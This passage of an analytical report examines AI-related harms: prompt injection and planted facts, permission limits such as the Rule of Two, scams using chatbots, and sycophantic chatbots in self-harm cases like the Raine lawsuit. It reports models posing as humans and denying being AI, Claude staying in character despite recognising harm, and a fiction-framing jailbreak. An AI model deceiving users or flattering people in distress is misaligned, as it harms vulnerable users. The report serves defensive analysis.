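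But the study was not designed to measure how often either kind of attack works. The researchers kept trying until they found failures, did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and gave the agents far more access than a careful company would. GTG-50020's theft is also evidence for the opposite conclusion, since an automated test environment has no owner to impersonate in a chat. Social manipulation probably matters most for agents that have their own inbox and talk to many people.

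### Planted facts

An outsider can also mislead a model without giving it any instruction. Suppose a fraudster posts a false helpline number for an airline on dozens of web pages, and an AI search tool repeats it to a stranded traveller, who calls and gives the fraudster a card number. The tool did what the traveller asked by finding a number on the web and reporting it. A conventional search engine can also list the false number, but it shows where each result came from, whereas an AI answer may present one number as if there were no doubt about it.

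In December 2024 The Guardian showed that invisible text on a web page could also make ChatGPT's search tool assess a product positively despite negative reviews on the same page. Kawada and Kellis found in 2026 that models trusted an answer more when it was presented as coming from a tool, and that the most convincing wrong answers were those that matched mistakes the model would normally make.

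Planted facts can also reach a model during training. Rescorla describes Russia's "Pravda" network, which publishes large amounts of material meant for AI developers to collect and train on. Developers try to filter out disinformation, but Rescorla thinks perfect filtering is probably impossible, because the only guide to which documents are accurate emerges from the training itself. An attacker may not need many documents. Rescorla cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 were enough for a successful attack.

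That number doesn't mean that 250 false articles could change what a chatbot says about a major war. A model will have read a huge amount about the war from other sources, and the false articles would have to compete with all of it. They are much more likely to change what it says about an obscure claim that no reliable source has denied.

This makes it hard to audit chatbots for such influence. If auditors ask about false stories found almost only on the network's sites, chatbots will probably repeat them often, but few real users may ever ask those questions. If auditors ask only common questions, they may miss the subjects on which the network has most influence. They also need to check whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through a web search, because a company can quickly block a site from its search tool, but removing something a model has learned is much harder.

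### Why limits on permissions reduce the harm

Nobody knows how to make a model that is never fooled by planted text, so Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

Suppose a company's email agents read 1,000 messages with planted instructions a year and obey 3% of them, resulting in 30 hijackings. If better training halves the rate, there will still be 15, and an attacker who can send more messages may bring the number back up to 30. If the company instead stops the agents from sending anything outside the company, all 30 hijackings still happen, but the hijacked agents can't email files to the attacker. Repeated attempts don't weaken this protection, just as they can't make an agent pay someone if it has no payment tool.

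Meta's Rule of Two, which Shapira and colleagues cite, turns this into a design rule. An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of the following: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. If a job requires all three, a person should approve the risky steps.

Such limits would have helped in several of the real and simulated attacks. The AI vendor's test environment could have held keys that worked only for testing and had a low spending cap, leaving GTG-50020 with little to steal. Rehberger's code would have done much less damage on an isolated machine with no stored passwords and no internet connection. The OpenClaw agent that accepted an impostor as its owner could have checked the account's permanent user ID, as it had in an earlier chat.

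But the limit has to be outside the model's control. Shapira and colleagues let their agents edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so a rule written there would last only until someone talked the agent into changing it. The company also has to find every route through which data can leave. In the EchoLeak attack, data left through a web address that Copilot's security rules already trusted, so the attack did not require Copilot to have permission to email strangers.

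An assistant that has to ask permission before every step saves the user little time, and people who see dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading. Claude Code's automatic check spares developers those interruptions, but it also removes a person who might have noticed a problem. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent read and draft freely, and to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new addresses.

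No permission setting would protect the traveller with the false helpline number, because the agent only gives an answer and the traveller makes the call. A better protection is to have the search tool take phone numbers only from a company's own website.

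## Fraud and scams

In most scams that involve an AI model, a criminal uses the model to write or speak messages that persuade a victim to send money. Persuading the victim is harder than getting the messages, which is usually easy because the criminal seldom has to get past a safeguard. A message such as "Good morning, did you sleep well?" looks harmless unless you know who is sending it and why.

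### Where a model saves a scammer work

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. It includes interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking victims, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding scam victims and chatting with them.

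Scammers want targets who have money and are lonely or trusting. Scam workers ask about a person's job, family and investments in the first few conversations, and drop anyone who looks unpromising. A model can do some of this sorting before a scammer makes contact. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude to build profiles of people's interests and habits from data stolen from their computers.

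The first message is often a text that pretends to have reached a wrong number. Some compounds have begun using models to write a different version for each recipient, but this is still uncommon. (In other scams the victim makes the first contact, for example by calling a false helpline number that an AI search tool has repeated.)

Models save the most labour while the scammer is building trust. In the 34 interviews that covered AI, from late 2024 onward, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted their chats into ChatGPT and asked it to draft replies, improve the tone or translate. This lets a worker who speaks only Chinese court someone in Spanish or Arabic. A few operations were testing whether one worker could use a model to hold several conversations at once.

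Once the victim trusts the scammer, senior staff take over. They show the victim small profits, sometimes allow a real withdrawal, and then press for larger sums. Insiders considered this stage and the laundering that follows too important to leave to a model.

Gressel and colleagues found no scam compound that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than using a model. If models become cheaper, gangs may have less reason to hold people captive, but the police will also have fewer compounds to raid.

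### Why filters miss a friendly conversation

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether filters could detect the trust-building stage. They had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, had experts in these scams partly check them, and ran them through moderation tools from three companies. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, but correctly identified none of the romance scams. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, but all for the wrong reasons. In one case, it classified affectionate teasing as harassment.

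The tools checked each message separately, and the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money. A filter that tracked the whole conversation might detect sudden intimacy followed by investment tips. But the company that runs the model may never see the request for money if a human makes it or if it is made on a different app.

A model could still warn people by saying that it is an AI. The researchers instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, then asked each one 100 times, in five different wordings, whether it was an AI. None ever said that it was. Those models are now old, but an operation in 2026 had similar success with newer ones.

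### Experiments with phishing emails

Spear phishing, or phishing aimed at a particular person, worked well long before chatbots. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites earlier research in which information from a target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. But researching each target took work, which held criminals back.

Researchers collected public Instagram posts from 200 accounts and had several models use them to write more than 18,000 phishing emails. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough to personalize the emails. Each email typically contained only one or two true details about the target, and the model made up the rest. Participants in a user study found the AI emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection.

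That comparison favours the models because they tailored every email to one person, whereas a lot of real phishing is mass mail. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of personal details. The researchers also never sent the emails to their targets, so they didn't test whether the emails would fool people in an ordinary inbox.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) isolates the effect of personal details by comparing AI-written messages with one another. Participants gave 1,436 ratings of messages with four levels of personalisation, and said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. The most personal messages scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personal on a 100-point scale. Each extra level raised the odds of choosing the link by about 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the least to the most personal messages. These are stated intentions,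 though, and people may be more or less careful with their own email.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers. The emails deceived 11% of them, or about 12 people. Because the group was small, the true rate for similar volunteers could be from about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen also tested the safeguards of six leading models, and those of several models failed almost completely against some kinds of attack.

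In 2025, a criminal could get a usable scam email from a leading model, and some older people would fall for it. To measure how much the model helped, researchers would need to send a similar group emails written by a competent human fraudster. Even if both kinds of email worked equally well, using the model would be far cheaper, as the study cited by GAO found.

### A week of chatting with a model

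Gressel and colleagues compared a model with humans. They told 22 volunteers that they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a human with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which paused before replying, made typing mistakes and went offline at night.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the agent more, and a difference in trust that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the agent. One called it "a very good listener", and another found it "almost addictive". When the agent forgot one volunteer's name, it apologised for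 being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted that.

The difference in installations was only six people. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the agent a productivity tool, which some people may have wanted more. The human partners were also beginners, while workers in scam compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

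The experiment is therefore good evidence that a 2025 model could pass as a human friend for a week, but weak evidence that it would take more money than an experienced scammer. The agent's success is still worrying because the volunteers were mostly university-educated and probably more used to technology than many victims.

### Scams that companies have found

In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that offered scammers several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Scammers could use the bot to write compliments to targets in the United States, Japan or Korea. More than 10,000 people used it each month to write messages, but nobody has counted the people they wrote to.

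Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an operation that used Claude to talk to victims directly. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that claimed to have only human members, but about three-quarters of the profiles users saw were Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas chatted with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. If one person can type 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to send that many.

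The studio did hire some people for things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Users paid for messages beyond a limited allowance, so the studio made money from the conversations and never had to steer anyone toward an investment. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued, including when the user had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress.

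This is large-scale observed misuse under the four grades of evidence. Anthropic gives no figure for what users paid. Individual payments may have been small compared with losses in an investment scam, but some people probably also lost what they believed was a relationship.

Employers are victims too. The August 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences and then to do the work, earning money for their country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to write basic code or professional messages without it. If so, this is one of the few frauds where most of the harm depended on a model, though they could presumably have used another chatbot instead.

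### Cloned voices

In an old scam, a caller phones a parent and pretends to be their child, sobbing that they have crashed a car and need money at once. In a newer version, the caller uses software to copy the child's voice. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims lost over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025, based on reports to its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

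Parents who get these calls rarely have a recording, so it is hard to check afterward whether the voice was a clone or a stranger crying. Some victims of real clones may also never suspect one. The true total lost to these calls could therefore be higher or lower, but it is small compared with the losses of businesses. The finance worker who sent $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues lost five times as much as that total. In the United States, 135 complaints about fraudulent business emails mentioned AI in 2025, and the average loss was about $224,000.

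### What "AI-related" means in the official figures

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI classed 22,364 of the complaints as AI-related, and these accounted for $893 million of the losses, or about 4%.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | $119,000 | $145,000 |
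| Business email | $3.0 billion | $30 million | $123,000 | $224,000 |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | $45,000 | $34,000 |
| Romance and family distress | $929 million | $19 million | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | $15,000 | $18,000 |

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. This could include complaints from people who put money into a fake AI trading scheme run entirely by humans, but it leaves out people who chatted with a model for months and thought it was a person. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. If every compound now works as the insiders described, the true share of investment fraud involving AI must be much higher than the 7% in the table.

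The figures also can't show a trend, because the FBI had no such category in earlier years, and they don't measure what AI added. AI-related losses are larger than average for investment and business email fraud but smaller for romance and technical support scams. Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret, because people who lose a lot may investigate more and so be more likely to discover that AI was involved.

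### One estimate under two assumptions

In the formula for extra harm, *c* is the share of the $632 million in AI-related investment losses that criminals would have taken without AI.

Suppose first that models only saved the scammers effort, and that workers typing their own messages would have taken 95% of the money anyway. The extra loss is

$632 million × (1 − 0.95) ≈ $32 million

Now suppose that models raised the scammers' success as much as the agent did in the week-long experiment. For every 46 people who complied with the model, 18 would have complied with a human, so *c* is 18/46, or about 39%. The extra loss is then

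$632 million × (1 − 0.39) ≈ $385 million

The second estimate is twelve times the first. If scammers used AI in half of all investment fraud, whether or not the victims noticed, the two estimates rise to about $216 million and $2.6 billion.

In 2025, *c* was probably closer to the lower assumption. Most workers in the compounds were using ChatGPT to help them write, rather than handing the conversation over to it as the experimenters did. But translation must have let those workers reach some victims they could not have courted before, and all of the losses from those victims are additional. The higher assumption will become more plausible if gangs start running scams the way the dating-app studio did.

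### Who loses most

People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 59% more than the year before. They lost $38,500 per complaint on average, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people have usually had longer to save, which probably explains much of the gap, but a smaller loss can still be all the money a young person has.

They also reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39% of the total, which is only slightly more than their 37% share of all losses. So there is no sign yet that AI has changed which age group suffers most. AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that all these figures are probably far too low because many victims never report a fraud.

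### Stopping the payment

Most ways to stop a scam work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the messages. The simplest is to call the person the scammer claims to be, on a number the victim already had, because the scammer could answer any number given in the scam. A parent who calls their child this way will find out the truth however good the imitation was, and so will an accountant who calls the chief executive before paying an invoice.

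Banks can do the same. In April 2025, fraudsters tricked an Oregon city government into sending over $6 million to an account they were using. The receiving bank had frozen money in that account a month earlier, after a similar fraud, so it asked the sending bank to check the payment instructions. The instructions were fake, and the sending bank was able to recall the money. The account's owner was also a scam victim. Criminals had told the owner to forward $1 million from the earlier fraud to Hong Kong.

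When victims report a transfer quickly, the FBI asks banks to freeze it. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 cases and saved 58% of the money at stake ($679 million of $1.16 billion), but these cases make up less than 1% of fraud complaints. If banks held large, unusual payments for a day, more victims would have time to reconsider or ask a relative.

Freezing bank transfers is less useful against the scams that most often involve AI. About 74% of AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, and banks cannot recall cryptocurrency payments. A bank can still question a customer who is about to buy a large amount of cryptocurrency for the first time. The FBI also tries to find and warn people while they are being defrauded in these scams. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded, and referred 38 to a specialist for suicide intervention. The bureau estimates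 that this work saved victims $226 million. That figure depends on a guess about how much more each victim would have paid, but one man was about to cash out $750,000 of his pension and another victim was about to sell her house.

Social networks and dating sites have to act early, because scammers try to move a promising victim to an encrypted app within the first few conversations. Removing the fake investment sites probably achieves less. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the seizure of 503. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of such a site, with its source code, costs a little over $200, so the gangs could replace all 503 for about $100,000. The operation also restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency, which will be much harder for them to replace.

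## Conversations that worsen self-harm and delusion

The dating-app studio used Claude to imitate affection for money. An ordinary chatbot can also harm someone in distress, without any criminal involved, by repeatedly agreeing with them when they confide in it.

### How a conversation gets worse

These conversations usually begin harmlessly. Someone who is lonely and can't sleep tells a chatbot about it, and the chatbot answers warmly. Most people would want the same from a friend, and refusing to talk might leave the person feeling more alone.

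The harm begins when the model affirms the person's beliefs as well as their feelings. A model that says "that sounds lonely" is acknowledging a feeling, but if it adds "your family doesn't really know you," it is making a claim about people it has never met. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example that suggests mania, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive 24 hours a day. If the model responds with friendly curiosity, it may strengthen the belief.

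Every message becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its next reply. After hundreds of intimate, despairing messages, the model is likely to reply in the same tone. A memory feature can carry the theme into new conversations by saving facts about the user for the model to draw on later. Meanwhile, the person may be talking less to people who would disagree.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

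Long conversations would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a 99% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 300 would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same calculation applies to repeated jailbreak attempts, but here the user isn't trying to get an unsafe reply. If the safeguards do weaken, unsafe replies will tend to come late in the conversation, when the person may rely on the chatbot most.

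### Why training on approval produces flattery

Developers often train a chatbot by having people choose the better of two answers. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people choose agreeable answers slightly too often, the chatbot learns to be agreeable. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and the models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

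In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too sycophantic. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Users in a trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Users rate an answer right after reading it, so their ratings don't measure whether the advice later turns out well.

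The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that users won't correct the problem themselves. The sycophantic model made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, but they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that follows its users' ratings will therefore tend to make this harm worse.

The experiments measured that effect on people's attitudes to everyday conflicts. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a flattering chatbot, so the experiments provide much stronger evidence for the early steps of this pathway than for the last one.

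### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The current version of their suit, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, quotes many of the conversations.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it about anxiety and emptiness by late autumn. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, and he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day. At that rate, a conversation would reach the 300 replies in the example above in about a day.

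The family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, kept talking after he told it about several attempts, and drew him away from them. Adam once wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." A filter for dangerous instructions would have allowed that reply because it contains none. The reply may still have done great harm, because it discouraged Adam from doing something that might have brought him help.

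According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but the system never ended a conversation. It gave a risk score of 0% to the last photograph Adam sent, which showed preparations for his death. A person who had read the earlier messages would very likely have scored it higher.

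The family also points out that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ChatGPT's replies tend to be longer than a teenager's messages and the count may include referrals to suicide hotlines.

Part of the case concerns OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. From July 2022, the guidelines required it to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. The family alleges that in February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care". They call these instructions contradictory. There are good reasons to keep talking to a suicidal person, but a model can do that without answering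 questions about methods.

The family also criticises how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The model got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but it scored 73.5% in later tests with several rounds of conversation. The tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop, but the later tests are much closer to how Adam used ChatGPT.

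The family cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update released on April 25, two weeks after Adam died. The admission doesn't establish that earlier versions were sycophantic, though they may have been.

### What OpenAI answers, and what both sides accept

OpenAI replied in court on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its claim that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company argues that Adam told ChatGPT he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also says he got detailed information from a website and another AI platform. If so, some of the information ChatGPT gave him was available elsewhere, though perhaps the months of sympathetic conversation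 were not.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted more than 100 times. According to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people and that they had ignored him (Claims Journal, 2025).

OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. The company's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to PC Gamer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and objected to OpenAI blaming Adam for breaking those terms.

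Both sides rely on the same conversations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the family quoted them selectively, but it does not call the quotations false. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Both sides accept that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT over several months and that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he get help. The family's own filing quotes him saying he had felt suicidal since he was about 11.

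They disagree about what the conversations did to him. The referrals show that one safeguard was working, but the conversations continued. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but they also made a bad reply more dangerous. This is traced harm by the grades of evidence used for other harms, although nobody knows what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

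### Getting round a safeguard without malice

ChatGPT once responded to a question from Adam with crisis resources instead of an answer. When he said he was building a character, it answered. This was technically a jailbreak, but Adam was also the person the safeguard was meant to protect. His family says ChatGPT had given him the idea by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

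Novelists do ask similar questions for their work, and a model that refused to discuss suicide in fiction would fail many of them. But ChatGPT had months of evidence that Adam was probably asking about himself. Safeguards for people in crisis have to account for users who hide the truth because they are ashamed or afraid that someone will stop them. Calling this misuse may help a company in court, but it doesn't make other users safer.

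### Where the other lawsuits stand

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide began before the Raine case. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused the deaths in these cases.

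Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025 and announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and the buyer will get users' data, except data from under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, which may include things people have told nobody else.

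OpenAI faces many more cases. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The court's order, *Order Re* (2026), lists Raine among the cases, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes all of them as arising from GPT-4o. Coordination means that one court oversees preparation for trial, but each family must still prove its own claim.

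These cases were moving slowly in late 2026. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from November, describes families who were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

More people have sued since the coordination. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of a 15-year-old. A California man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Because he survived, he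 can testify and doctors can examine him, which may provide better evidence than transcripts alone. A father has also sued Google over his adult son's conversations with Gemini.

Nine states are also suing OpenAI. Florida filed first, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

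The states may have an easier case to prove than the families. A claim that OpenAI misled the public depends largely on what the company said and knew, so a state could perhaps win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. But the eight October suits were less than two months old in early December, and nine state courts could reach different conclusions.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

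A few dozen lawsuits can't show how common these conversations are. The best-known estimates are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They are percentages, which can be converted to numbers of people because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
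|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the total number of people is smaller than the sum of the groups. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

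The estimates come from software that looks for rare events, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Suppose that 0.1% of users were planning suicide, and that the software detected 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of them would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but they show that the 1.2 million figure could include many mistakes. The figure also leaves out people who hide their intentions.

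Even a perfect count would measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. A service with 800 million users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. In the 2023 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults reported having made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the weekly figure of 1.2 million, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the same people are counted again from one week to the next.

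Altman's estimate has the same limitation. In an interview in September 2025, he reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that about a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of those who die each week had been talking to it. The calculation assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it would produce the same number whether ChatGPT prevented suicides or contributed to them.

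A small effect could still matter. If the conversations raised or lowered the risk of suicide among these users by 2%, about 30 more or 30 fewer people would die each week. Either change would be 0.2% of suicides worldwide, far too small to notice in national statistics.

### Studies of conversations and patients

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their own messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in long conversations.

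This fits OpenAI's admission about long conversations, but the direction of cause is unclear. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone talking, or a longer conversation may make such a declaration more likely. The researchers also chose people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users.

Clinical records avoid some of this selection. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients, fewer than one in a thousand, whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. But a note that a patient's delusions worsened during chatbot use doesn't establish that the chatbot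 was responsible, because someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more as a result of the illness.

Anthropic researchers studied a much broader group in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They used a model to check about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of "disempowerment", which includes distorting a user's beliefs about reality or taking over their decisions. For example, Claude might confirm someone's theory that the neighbours are spying on them. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality.

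Severe cases are therefore a small share of conversations, but they could still affect many people because so many use chatbots. The study measured the potential for harm, since transcripts seldom show what users did afterwards. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. This finding, which comes from real conversations instead of a laboratory, supports the explanation that training on approval produces sycophancy.

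### People whom chatbots have helped

Some people say a chatbot kept them alive. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from the lawsuits. The students judged the effect themselves, and nobody knows how they would have felt without the app. The survey also couldn't reach anyone who had died.

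The evidence is stronger for chatbots that specialists build for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use a chatbot called Therabot or to wait. After four weeks, symptoms among Therabot users with depression had fallen by about 51% on average, more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody was doing for Adam. The trial also compared Therabot with no new treatment, so it doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist.

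These results make a simple ban on emotional conversations hard to justify. Many people who confide in ChatGPT in the middle of the night have nobody else awake to talk to, and some can't afford a therapist. Chatbots may well help many people slightly and harm a few severely, in which case an average over all users would hide the severe harms.

### What would show that a chatbot caused harm

In a single case, the order of events can provide some evidence of a chatbot's influence. If someone held a delusion before they first mentioned it to a chatbot, the chatbot didn't create it, though it may have strengthened it. If the person repeatedly planned to tell a relative and dropped the idea right after a chatbot's reply, the case that the chatbot influenced them is stronger. Investigators would need the full transcript, medical records and accounts from people who knew the person. Even then,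 they couldn't rule out that the person would have died anyway.

Heavy chatbot users tend to be worse off, but distress can also cause heavy use, so researchers need to compare similar people to find the average effect. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long they used it, so the study doesn't show that longer use caused the loneliness.

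AI companies could use experiments they already run to measure whether a new model harms users. OpenAI often tests a new version of a model by giving it to a random group of users and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. It could also compare how many people in each group later show explicit signs of suicidal planning, or stop mentioning friends and family. The company wouldn't have to give anyone a model it believed to be dangerous. The comparison would miss users who left or died, so researchers would ideally link it to health records, with the users' consent. Outside researchers should check the results, because the company would have a reason not to publish bad ones.

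### What has changed since 2025

Age checks are the most visible change. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began using software to estimate users' ages in January 2026. Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the Raines had asked for mandatory age verification, parental controls, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. But according to Edelson PC, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. An age check would have protected him only if it had changed how ChatGPT responded to him. Parental controls might have helped more, because they can alert a parent when the system detects a teenager in distress.

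According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI also began sending chats with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which follow its safety rules more consistently. ChatGPT already referred people to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. Rerouting should be better than adding another phone number to the reply, but it works only if the software detects the danger, and the software had given Adam's last photograph a score of 0%.

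In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy. That choice is defensible because a visit from armed officers can endanger a person in crisis. Contacting a friend the user chose in advance seems better.

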